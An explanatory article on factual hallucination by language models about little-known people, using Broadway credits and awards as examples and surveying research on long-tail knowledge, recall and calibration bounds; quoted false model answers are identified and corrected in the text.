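# Factual hallucination by language models on questions about little-known people

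## What mistakes do language models make about little-known people?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and many people use them to look up facts, including facts about other people. Some of the answers contain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A hallucinated sentence has the same kinds of detail as a true one, such as names and dates, and the same confident tone. When the person is little known, most readers have no knowledge of their own to check it against.

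To answer "Which actors began on Broadway, and what awards did they win?", a model has to choose actors who fit the description, identify the production and usually the role that began each career, date that debut, and attribute awards to the right person for the right performance. It can name a suitable actor and the correct debut, and in the same sentence list an award the actor never won.

Several research papers print answers to almost exactly this question because it belongs to AlpacaEval, a collection of about 800 instructions for testing chatbots. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) reproduces it as the first example in one of its datasets. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) prints the answers of several versions of Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. One answer correctly placed Meryl Streep's Broadway debut in 1975, in *Trelawny of the "Wells"*, but credited her with three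 Tony Awards, the main prizes of the Broadway theatre. Streep has one Tony nomination and no wins, though she has won three Academy Awards, the same number as the Tonys in the answer.

### What counts as a Broadway credit

"Broadway" has a narrower meaning than many of these answers give it. It covers 41 professional theatres in Manhattan's Theater District, each with at least 500 seats, according to the Miami Herald's *Broadway's Tiers Explained*. The standard record is the Internet Broadway Database (IBDB), run by the trade association for theatre owners and producers. It lists New York Broadway productions, plus a few productions in other theatres that the Tony committee ruled eligible. It leaves out off-Broadway, regional and touring productions, except for occasional notes on a performer's page.

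Actors in different productions of the same show can therefore have different credits. *Little Shop of Horrors* ran for 2,209 performances off-Broadway and reached Broadway only in 2003, 21 years after it opened, according to Playbill's *If a Show Played Off-Broadway for Years, Is Its Broadway Bow*. An actor from the original cast has no Broadway credit for that run. *Self-Improving Model Steering* (2025) prints an answer in which Meta's Llama3-8B makes a similar mistake, placing Hugh Jackman's 1998 production of *Oklahoma!* on Broadway. A modified version of the model correctly placed it at the Royal National Theatre in London.

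A performer's first credit is also easy to confuse with a famous one. Kelli O'Hara originated a leading part in *The Light in the Piazza* in 2005, but she made her Broadway debut in the ensemble of *Jekyll & Hyde*. Playbill's *10 Broadway Stars You Never Knew Started Out in the Chorus* includes her. The phrase "began on Broadway" is also ambiguous. Elaine Stritch made her professional stage debut in 1944 and her Broadway debut in 1946, so whether she belongs on a list of performers who began on Broadway depends on how strictly one reads the request.

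Dates need the same care, because a performer's Broadway debut could be dated from either the first preview or the official opening. Broadway shows usually play previews, which are public performances before the opening. IBDB lists the first preview of the musical *If/Then* as 5 March 2014 and its opening as 30 March. When previews start in December and the show opens in January, the choice of date changes the year of the debut.

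The *If/Then* record also lists the opening-night cast separately from the replacements who took over roles later. It is false to say that a replacement "originated the role", however long she played it. The difference also affects prizes, because the Tony Awards' *Rules and Regulations 2025-2026* define the eligible performer as the one under contract for the role on the opening date. The rules divide performers into eight categories by leading or featured role, play or musical, and actor or actress. Performers billed above the title on opening night are normally placed in a leading category, as BroadwayWorld's *Recap Tony Awards Eligibility Decisions of the 2025/26 Season* (2026) explains, but the Tony Awards committee can decide otherwise. In 2026 it placed Luke Evans, Stephanie Hsu and others from *The Rocky Horror Show* in leading categories by specific rulings. A model that infers the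 category from the size of the part will therefore sometimes be wrong.

### How a model comes to answer

A model learns most of what it can state about actors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow requests.

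Developers then turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to answer requests helpfully. Lin and colleagues describe the usual procedure as two steps. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, many of them written by people. They then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of response that human or automated judges score highly.

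A chatbot without a search tool or a supplied document answers from memory, using what training stored in the model's numerical parameters rather than consulting a copy of the training text. With web search, the system first retrieves pages, then uses them as additional input to write its answer. In either case, the model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

Most facts about most performers appear in few documents, and researchers call such facts the long tail. Many web pages mention Meryl Streep's first Oscar, whereas a minor actor's first stage credit may survive in a programme, a database entry and one local review. Lin and colleagues classed the American actress Marianne McAndrew, who played Irene Molloy in the film of *Hello, Dolly!*, as "very rare" based on her presence in Wikipedia. They asked three instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 70B for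 her biography. All three gave the right role, but two dated the film to 1964 and one to 1968; it came out in 1969. One gave her birthplace as Fort Ord, California, and the other two gave Chicago, with different birth dates. One biography listed her first film as *The Slender Thread* in 1965, and another listed *The Cardinal* in 1963. One named two husbands, and another described a later career as an estate agent. The contradictions between the biographies are enough to show that some of these details are false.

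### Outdated, disputed and missing facts

Some wrong answers are outdated rather than hallucinated, because they were true when the model's training text ended. For example, a model may report one Tony for an actor who has since won a second. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separate outdated answers from hallucinations because outdated answers still agree with the training data. Their example is a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which still names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games. Correcting an outdated answer requires newer information, but a model can avoid inventing an answer without any added knowledge, by declining to answer.

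Researchers have not settled whether outdated answers count as hallucinations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) bases its tests on an older taxonomy that lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination. Two studies may therefore count the same outdated answer differently, which would mean their error rates are not directly comparable.

Disputed facts raise another difficulty. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if something in the training data supports it. Disputes about people are often minor and depend on how strictly one reads a term. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had pairs of annotators check some of the same machine-written biographies, and the pairs occasionally disagreed, for example about whether the actor Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, was "a producer". They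 also disagreed about the month of a cricketer's first match for England, when the source gave only the date of his call-up to the squad. Preview and opening dates can cause similar disagreements.

An answer can leave out an important fact without stating anything false. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that covers her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. An account of an actor's career that lists every nomination but leaves out the only win would have the same defect. Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports, does not measure such omissions.

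### Kinds of false statement

*HAD* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, divides factual hallucinations into contradictions, which conflict with established knowledge, and fabrications, which cannot be verified and may have no record to conflict with. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes much the same division. Fabrications are the greater problem with little-known people, because there is little information to check them against. Errors about performers fall into more specific types.

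- A wrong credit gives someone a role or production that belongs to another person or to nobody. In an answer that *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) prints from an experimental model, Daniel Day-Lewis made his Broadway debut as Anne Sullivan, Helen Keller's teacher, in *The Miracle Worker*.

- A wrong date can accompany a right or a wrong credit. Google's Gemma2-9B-it put Robert De Niro's Broadway debut in 1964, in an answer that *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) reproduces, while one of the Llama-2 versions put it in 1965. At least one of the two is wrong.

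- A nomination turns into a win. The experimental model that cast Day-Lewis as Anne Sullivan also gave Al Pacino Oscars for *Serpico* and *The Godfather*, films for which he received only nominations. Gemma's answer combined this error with a wrong credit: it awarded Streep a Tony for *The Cherry Orchard*, when her one nomination was for *27 Wagons Full of Cotton*.

- The prize is real but the work, category or year is wrong. One version of Llama3-8B credited Jackman's 2004 Tony to *Les Misérables*, though he won it for *The Boy from Oz*. Years slip easily because the Tony ceremony comes near the end of a season, so a performance that opened in the autumn wins in the following calendar year.

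- Two people merge into one. Among the biographies that Min and colleagues collected is a reply to a request about John Estes that describes William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The annotators marked its statements irrelevant, since they concerned a different man. Such an error is awkward to catch because a search for the details will confirm them.

- The person does not exist. *HAD* has a category for made-up entities and a separate one for made-up claims about real ones. Bang and colleagues probe for the former with questions about nonexistent things, and illustrate the problem with a fictitious Hong Kong bookshop that a model goes on to describe. A request for a list of actors invites the same thing in the form of a likely-sounding name with a likely-sounding debut, although the answers quoted above all name real performers.

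Models also mix true and false claims in the same sentence. In one biography from Min and colleagues' data, a single sentence listed three television programmes for the performer Ylona Garcia, but Wikipedia supported her appearance in only one of them. Researchers therefore usually check atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, rather than whole sentences.

### Thirty unsupported claims from 2023

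The most detailed public analysis of such errors in biographies covers only 30 claims. Min and colleagues asked chatbots for biographies and had people compare each atomic fact with Wikipedia. They then randomly sampled 30 claims by PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, that the annotators had marked as unsupported, and worked out what had gone wrong in each.

| What went wrong | Claims | Share |
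|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts a word, number, date or name | 10 | 33.3% |
| One Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim in a less literal way | 3 | 10.0% |
| The page as a whole lacks something it should contain if the claim were true | 7 | 23.3% |
| The claim is a matter of opinion | 5 | 16.7% |
| The claim is irrelevant to the person | 1 | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% |
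| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | 10.0% |

The largest group of mistakes consists of near misses. PerplexityAI's answer gave the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's Pitcher of the Year award, but Wikipedia lists Pitcher of the Week. Changing that one word turns a weekly award into one for the whole season, yet the sentence is still plausible. Another answer gave 25 November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen. Wikipedia gives November 2020, and the annotators finished their work around April 2023, so the date in the answer was still in the future when the system produced it.

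Less literal contradictions come from misreading. In one example, a model turned a remark about an eighteenth-century earl whose grandfather was James II into a claim that the modern politician William Waldegrave was the king's grandson.

The seven page-level cases are harder to judge. One answer listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but her Wikipedia page does not mention the film, and the film's page does not mention her. These omissions are good evidence against a notable role in a well-known film, but they would be much weaker evidence against a bit part. In a separate check of 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT made about rare people, Min and colleagues found that other web sources confirmed three.

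By a strict count, 20 of the 30 claims look like factual errors, and for seven of those the evidence is a lack of supporting information. The remaining ten include three annotator mistakes and one error in Wikipedia. Its article on the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala credited him with several awards as a debut director in one passage but listed a single award in a table. The shares are percentages of the claims already marked as unsupported, not of everything the system wrote. With only 30 claims, moving one to another row changes both rows' shares by more than three percentage points, and the system dates from 2023. The sample shows what can go wrong even with search, but it is of little use for estimating how often current systems err.

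### Exact answers that change

Language models can give a specific wrong answer even when told to answer only if they know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving its lead author, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for his birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so all three were wrong.

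They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave one on learning and playing games at MIT in 2007. All three titles are plausible for a researcher in his field, but every title and year is wrong. Kalai finished in 2001. OpenAI's announcement of the paper attributes three wrong titles to a single chatbot, but in the paper's table they come from three different models. The birthday question is therefore better evidence that a single model gives different answers to the same question. Someone who asked it only once would have received a precise date, with no sign that asking again would produce a different one.

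## Why are facts about little-known people poorly learned?

A language model learns facts as a by-product of predicting text. During pretraining, it processes a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's weights, its numerical parameters, to make the actual next token more probable in that context. Suppose a document states that Meryl Streep won her first Academy Award for *Kramer vs. Kramer*. To predict the title well, the model needs weights that link it to both Streep's name and the words about a first Academy Award. Training on one document strengthens these links only a little.

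Facts about little-known people are also repeated less often in training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, think it plausible that one pass through Wikipedia presents the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, a million times. Meryl Streep's prizes recur thousands of times, whereas a little-known person's debut recorded in three documents produces only three small updates to the model's weights.

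*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how a trained model retrieves a fact. Early attention layers, which move information between words, combine the parts of a name into one internal representation. Feed-forward layers then work much like a lookup table, adding what training has associated with that name. A late attention layer selects the item that the sentence calls for, such as a debut rather than a birthplace. If training never linked the debut to the name, this layer has no correct item to select.

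### Counting the documents behind an answer

Two studies from late 2022 measured the effect of repetition. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions. They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of text to record which people, places and things each document mentioned, and counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For example, a document was relevant to the question of where the poet Dante was born if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

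The count of relevant documents is rough. When the researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. Still, the count predicted accuracy better than simpler counts did. For facts whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one alone had no correlation with accuracy. So if hardly anyone wrote about an actor's debut, the fame of the actor or the show would not help a model answer a question about it.

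Rare questions do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who had the relevant text did best on the rarest ones. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had started with many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had started with few, because the first model had done badly on those too. A little of the drop may have come from training the second model for 30% fewer steps, but the experiment is good evidence that the relevant documents produce the accuracy.

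Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which doesn't require access to the training text. They built a test called PopQA, with about 14,000 questions, by filling templates with facts from the Wikidata database. The facts cover 16 kinds of relation, including a person's occupation and a film's director. Page views predicted accuracy for almost every relation. The correlation was stronger in larger models, at roughly 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Min and colleagues later found that the factual precision of machine-written biographies also fell as the people became rarer.

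### Do larger models close the gap?

In 2022, larger models were only slightly better at answering questions about little-known subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% correctly, and GPT-3, which probably has about 175 billion, answered 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that extra size mainly helps with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found more benefit. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match people. Their paper's introduction gives a quadrillion for "competitive" accuracy, which is still several thousand times the size of BLOOM-176B. The two papers may disagree partly because they used different questions, since Mallen and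 colleagues suspected that older question sets leaned towards popular subjects.

Models have since become much better at obscure facts, and size still accounts for much of the difference between them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some questions asked for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Among 93 open models of known size, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score, though the gain depended heavily on the tier.

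| Tier, from easiest to most obscure | Percentage points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 2.2 |

Small models already answer most of the easiest questions, which leaves little room for improvement, while the largest open models still miss most of the hardest. This pattern is partly built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models, from small to large, could answer them. The strongest models score about 22% to 28% on the hardest tier, and Li attributes some of that to lucky or partly informed guesses. Refusals also count as wrong answers, so the scores understate what a cautious model has stored. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% overall, compared with 73.5% for the older Opus 4.6, probably because it declines to answer more often.

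Newer models did not do noticeably better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, release date added almost nothing to the prediction once Li had accounted for size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, earlier research estimated that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li's explanation is that better training can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact has to take up space. The year a society was founded and an actor's first credit are arbitrary in this sense, because nobody can work them out from general knowledge.

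Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against publication databases. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in the training text. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation across these models, and 74% to 94% within a single model family. Because the two terms add, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 among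 Meta's Llama models, and ten times as many works on the topic raised it by about 0.08 across the families.

Smith and colleagues suggest that interference is the reason. A model holds more facts than it has separate internal dimensions, so the representations of different facts overlap. More mentions of a fact strengthen its signal, and more parameters reduce the overlap that obscures it. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The references are also not about people, though they too consist of names, titles and dates that a model must either have stored or make up.

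A small recent check also supports the 2022 counting method. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audited 700 sentences from model answers. The sentences were correct 24% of the time when their subject and object never appeared together in the reference text, and 81% of the time when they appeared together at least 20 times.

### Experiments on invented people

Facts that appear often in web text usually also appear in many wordings, so it is hard to tell whether the repetition or the varied wording matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, separated the two by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each biography stated each attribute in one sentence. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the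 biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half.

When trained on a single biography per person, the model answered only 9.7% of the questions, even though it had seen each biography hundreds of times and could reproduce the text almost perfectly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. Using a larger model or more repetition did not help. When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

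To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time before the text reached the words just before the employer's name, and 100% of the time at those words. The model had learned the employer as the continuation of a particular birth date, city, university and subject, so a question that gave only the name lacked the text the model needed to recall the employer. With five varied biographies per person, classifiers could read nearly all the attributes as soon as the name had appeared.

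Suppose an actor's only biography is a programme note that several websites copied word for word. A model might complete the note from its opening lines but still fail when asked where the actor made her debut, because the copies give it more exposures to the same text without adding any variety.

Training on well-documented people can partly offset this problem. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The varied biographies probably taught the model to attach attributes to names, and it then did the same for people with a single biography. General text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the similar form of the biographies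 seems to matter. Mixing questions into the training text from the start also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on people with a single biography. Real pretraining text contains both text about celebrities and question-and-answer pages, so models probably learn about minor actors with a standard entry in a film or theatre database better than one would expect from the 9.7% figure.

### How much a model can store

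Storage space could also be a limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured models' storage capacity in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Each invented person's birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes about 16 bits. They increased the number of people until the models could learn no more. Capacity was about two bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit per parameter when it presented each fact 100 times.

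At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Current models are far larger. Too few exposures therefore explains better than too little space why a model hasn't learned about a Broadway debut. Even the lower capacity estimate assumes 100 exposures, many more than a fact in a handful of documents normally gets. Kalai and colleagues link a base model's minimum error rate to the share of facts that appear only once.

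These measurements came from text that contained only useful facts. When the researchers mixed in seven parts of uninformative text for each useful part, the model's capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold if each fact was seen 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if each was seen 1,000 times. The uninformative text therefore mainly impaired the learning of rarer facts. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. A debut recorded in a reliable reference work may therefore be more likely to be learned than one that appears equally often in miscellaneous pages.

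### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions, since models often do worse when a question reverses the order used in the source. They ran each prompt eight times and counted a fact as recalled only if most of the answers to each of the four recall questions were right.

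By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without step-by-step reasoning. Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, storage failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures became more common.

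The recall test is demanding, so a user who asks one ordinary question should see fewer failures. In the original direction alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored. The facts are also fairly prominent, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, because they all come from Wikipedia, and many minor stage actors have no page there. The near-complete storage figures therefore do not contradict Li's low scores on the most obscure tiers. Those questions are about much more obscure subjects, and Li did not test whether a passage would have helped the model recall the answer.

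Many current chatbots write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps them recall stored facts. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found to be stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least popular pages and by 11.3 points for the most popular. Li's results fit this pattern. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, the average gain was only 2.3 points. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure. Some models scored up to 11 points lower with reasoning, largely because they refused more often.

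Reasoning helps models answer questions like "Where did she make her debut?", which is surprising because such questions have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found two reasons, which they report in *Thinking to Recall*. One is that reasoning gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of this filler, performance on the first set declined.

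The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the one in question. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This short list provided most of the benefit of reasoning. For an actor, the title of a later show or the name of a director might help. But the model produces these facts from memory too, and when some of them were false, the final answer was much more likely to be false. For example, an invented co-star could lead the model to the wrong production.

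*Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model's internal state identifies the right answer perfectly, yet the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and concluded that by default they do not retrieve stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their retrieval.

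Reasoning can also lead a model to leave out a credible account. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which credible accounts differ. Larger models were better at giving every account, and reasoning helped some of them. But in two examples, a model with reasoning on treated one account as the consensus and left out the other, which it had included with reasoning off. Reasoning could similarly lead a model to give only one date for a debut that one source dates from the first preview and another from the opening night.

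### Why a typical fact takes the missing one's place

When a model has no usable record of a particular actor's debut, it still has a lot of information about debuts in general. After the words "She made her Broadway debut in", training text almost always continues with a year or a title. The model has also learned roughly when actors of her generation started out, which shows had large casts, and which prizes usually follow. These patterns make some continuations more probable than others, and the model can write one of them as easily as it writes a fact it has learned.

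Zucchet and colleagues trained a small language model on invented biographies, with new wording each time a person appeared, and tracked how well it predicted each attribute. The model quickly learned how common each value was in the whole population, such as the share of people born in a given city, without connecting any value to a name. Its predictions then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau was the time the attention layers took to learn to look back at the name, since it disappeared when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one.

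In the earlier phases of training, when the model was given a name that was not in its training text, it assigned probabilities that matched the frequencies in the whole population, which is the best anyone could do without information about the person. When it started to learn facts about individuals, it also started to hallucinate, putting high probability on particular wrong values for people who were not in the training text. It was less confident about these people than about those in the training text, but still far more confident than it should have been. Perhaps the mechanism that looks up facts by name produces an answer for any name.

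When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau became shorter, but the model learned more slowly about the people who appeared least often. In the first few hundred steps of further training on new people, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original people and gained very little about the new ones. Repeating some of the old biographies alongside the new ones only partly prevented this.

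Models can often answer some questions correctly by guessing the typical answer. Mallen and colleagues found that models were fairly accurate about countries even for unpopular subjects, apparently because the name often indicates the answer, and that for colours they tended to give the most common answer, such as red. Occupations, authors and directors were harder to guess, and in larger models accuracy on them depended much more on popularity. An actor's nationality is also fairly easy to guess, but her first production could be any of thousands. The false claim that Streep won three Tonys may be a guess of this kind, since a long and celebrated acting career often includes one.

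## Would error-free training text prevent invented facts?

Mistakes in the training text explain some wrong answers. For example, a model that learned from the inconsistent Wikipedia article on Sajid Nadiadwala could repeat the article's error about his awards. Correcting every such page would remove these errors, but a model would still invent facts. Kalai and Vempala (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2024) proved that a base model will generate false statements at a predictable minimum rate even if its training text contains only true ones. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the text and that the facts follow no pattern. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version of the 2025 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

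### Calibration and arbitrary facts

Statisticians call the condition on the probabilities calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain, and her other predictions are equally accurate. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala compare what the model writes with natural text. The model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a probability of, say, one in a million each also have an average probability of one in a million in natural text, and the same holds at every other level. This is a modest requirement, since a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day also meets it.

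The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as the date of an actor's Broadway debut or what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. The inequality 17 < 252,395 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it. A model can be good at predicting likely words and still get arbitrary facts wrong. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" is useful, but if a program writes whole sentences about people's lunches by choosing among likely words, most of those sentences will be false.

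How often a model does this depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Nobody can count those facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, now known as the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose someone collects 1,000 mentions of debut dates at random, and 200 of them concern actors who appear only once in the collection. The chance that the next mention concerns an actor not yet in the collection is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. This works because each of the 1,000 mentions was equally likely to have been collected last, and the last one would have added a new actor only if that actor appears nowhere else in the collection.

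Even very large collections of training text contain singletons, which are items that appear exactly once. Developers remove duplicates from the text, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data the share of singletons stays constant as the collection grows.

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues derive the minimum error rate from a four-step comparison between writing text and judging whether a given statement is valid.

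1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only statements from V.
2. Make a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked evenly at random.
3. Turn the base model into a judge. It accepts a statement as valid if the model would generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it.
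4. Compare the judge's mistakes with the false statements that the model itself generates.

The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the base model is false.
- err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. Add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the statements the judge accepts, do the same with their probabilities in the training distribution, and δ is the difference between the two totals.

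The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes true and false statements. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test.

Rejected true statements also lead to false ones. Their share of the training distribution is twice their share of the test, and a calibrated model must give rejected statements the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. But the model gives each rejected true statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability given to rejected statements must go to false ones.

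Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, check the inequality against models that never err. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its δ is close to 1, which cancels the other terms. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly is calibrated and can tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, so the inequality again requires no errors. A model that only recites the training text also avoids errors, but it assigns no probability to the true statements missing from the text, and its δ is about as large as their share.

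Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. It minimises a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that if a developer slightly raised or lowered the probabilities of all the accepted statements and rescaled the rest to compensate, the loss would change at a rate equal to δ. So if δ is not zero, a small change in one direction would reduce the loss, and training is not yet complete. Measurements support the assumption that δ is small. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all its base models, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered directly.

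### A worked example with debut dates

To apply the inequality to questions, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, and that "I don't know" is also valid. A model can memorise the answers in its training text. If the text never gives an actor's debut date, the correct date might as well have been chosen after training ended, so the judge does no better on that actor than a coin toss. Doubling its 50% error rate gives 100%, which means that the minimum for err is roughly the share of questions whose answers are missing from the text. The Good-Turing estimate supplies that share. With a probability of at least 99%,

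err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question is m.

Suppose the training text gives debut dates 1,000 times. The dates of 200 actors appear once each, and the other 800 mentions repeat the dates of better-known actors. The singleton rate is 20%, so the bound suggests that a calibrated base model will give false dates for at least about 20% of questions about debuts, if people ask about each actor as often as the text mentions them. The errors need not be about those 200 actors. In the proof, an ideal model memorises all 200 dates and gives false ones for actors whose dates never appear. Real models also fail to learn many facts that they have seen once, so their error rates can be much higher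 than the bound.

Even when the year of a debut is known, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so the term 2/m subtracts only about half a percentage point. If the debut could have been in any of 50 years, there are more than 18,000 wrong dates and the term is close to zero.

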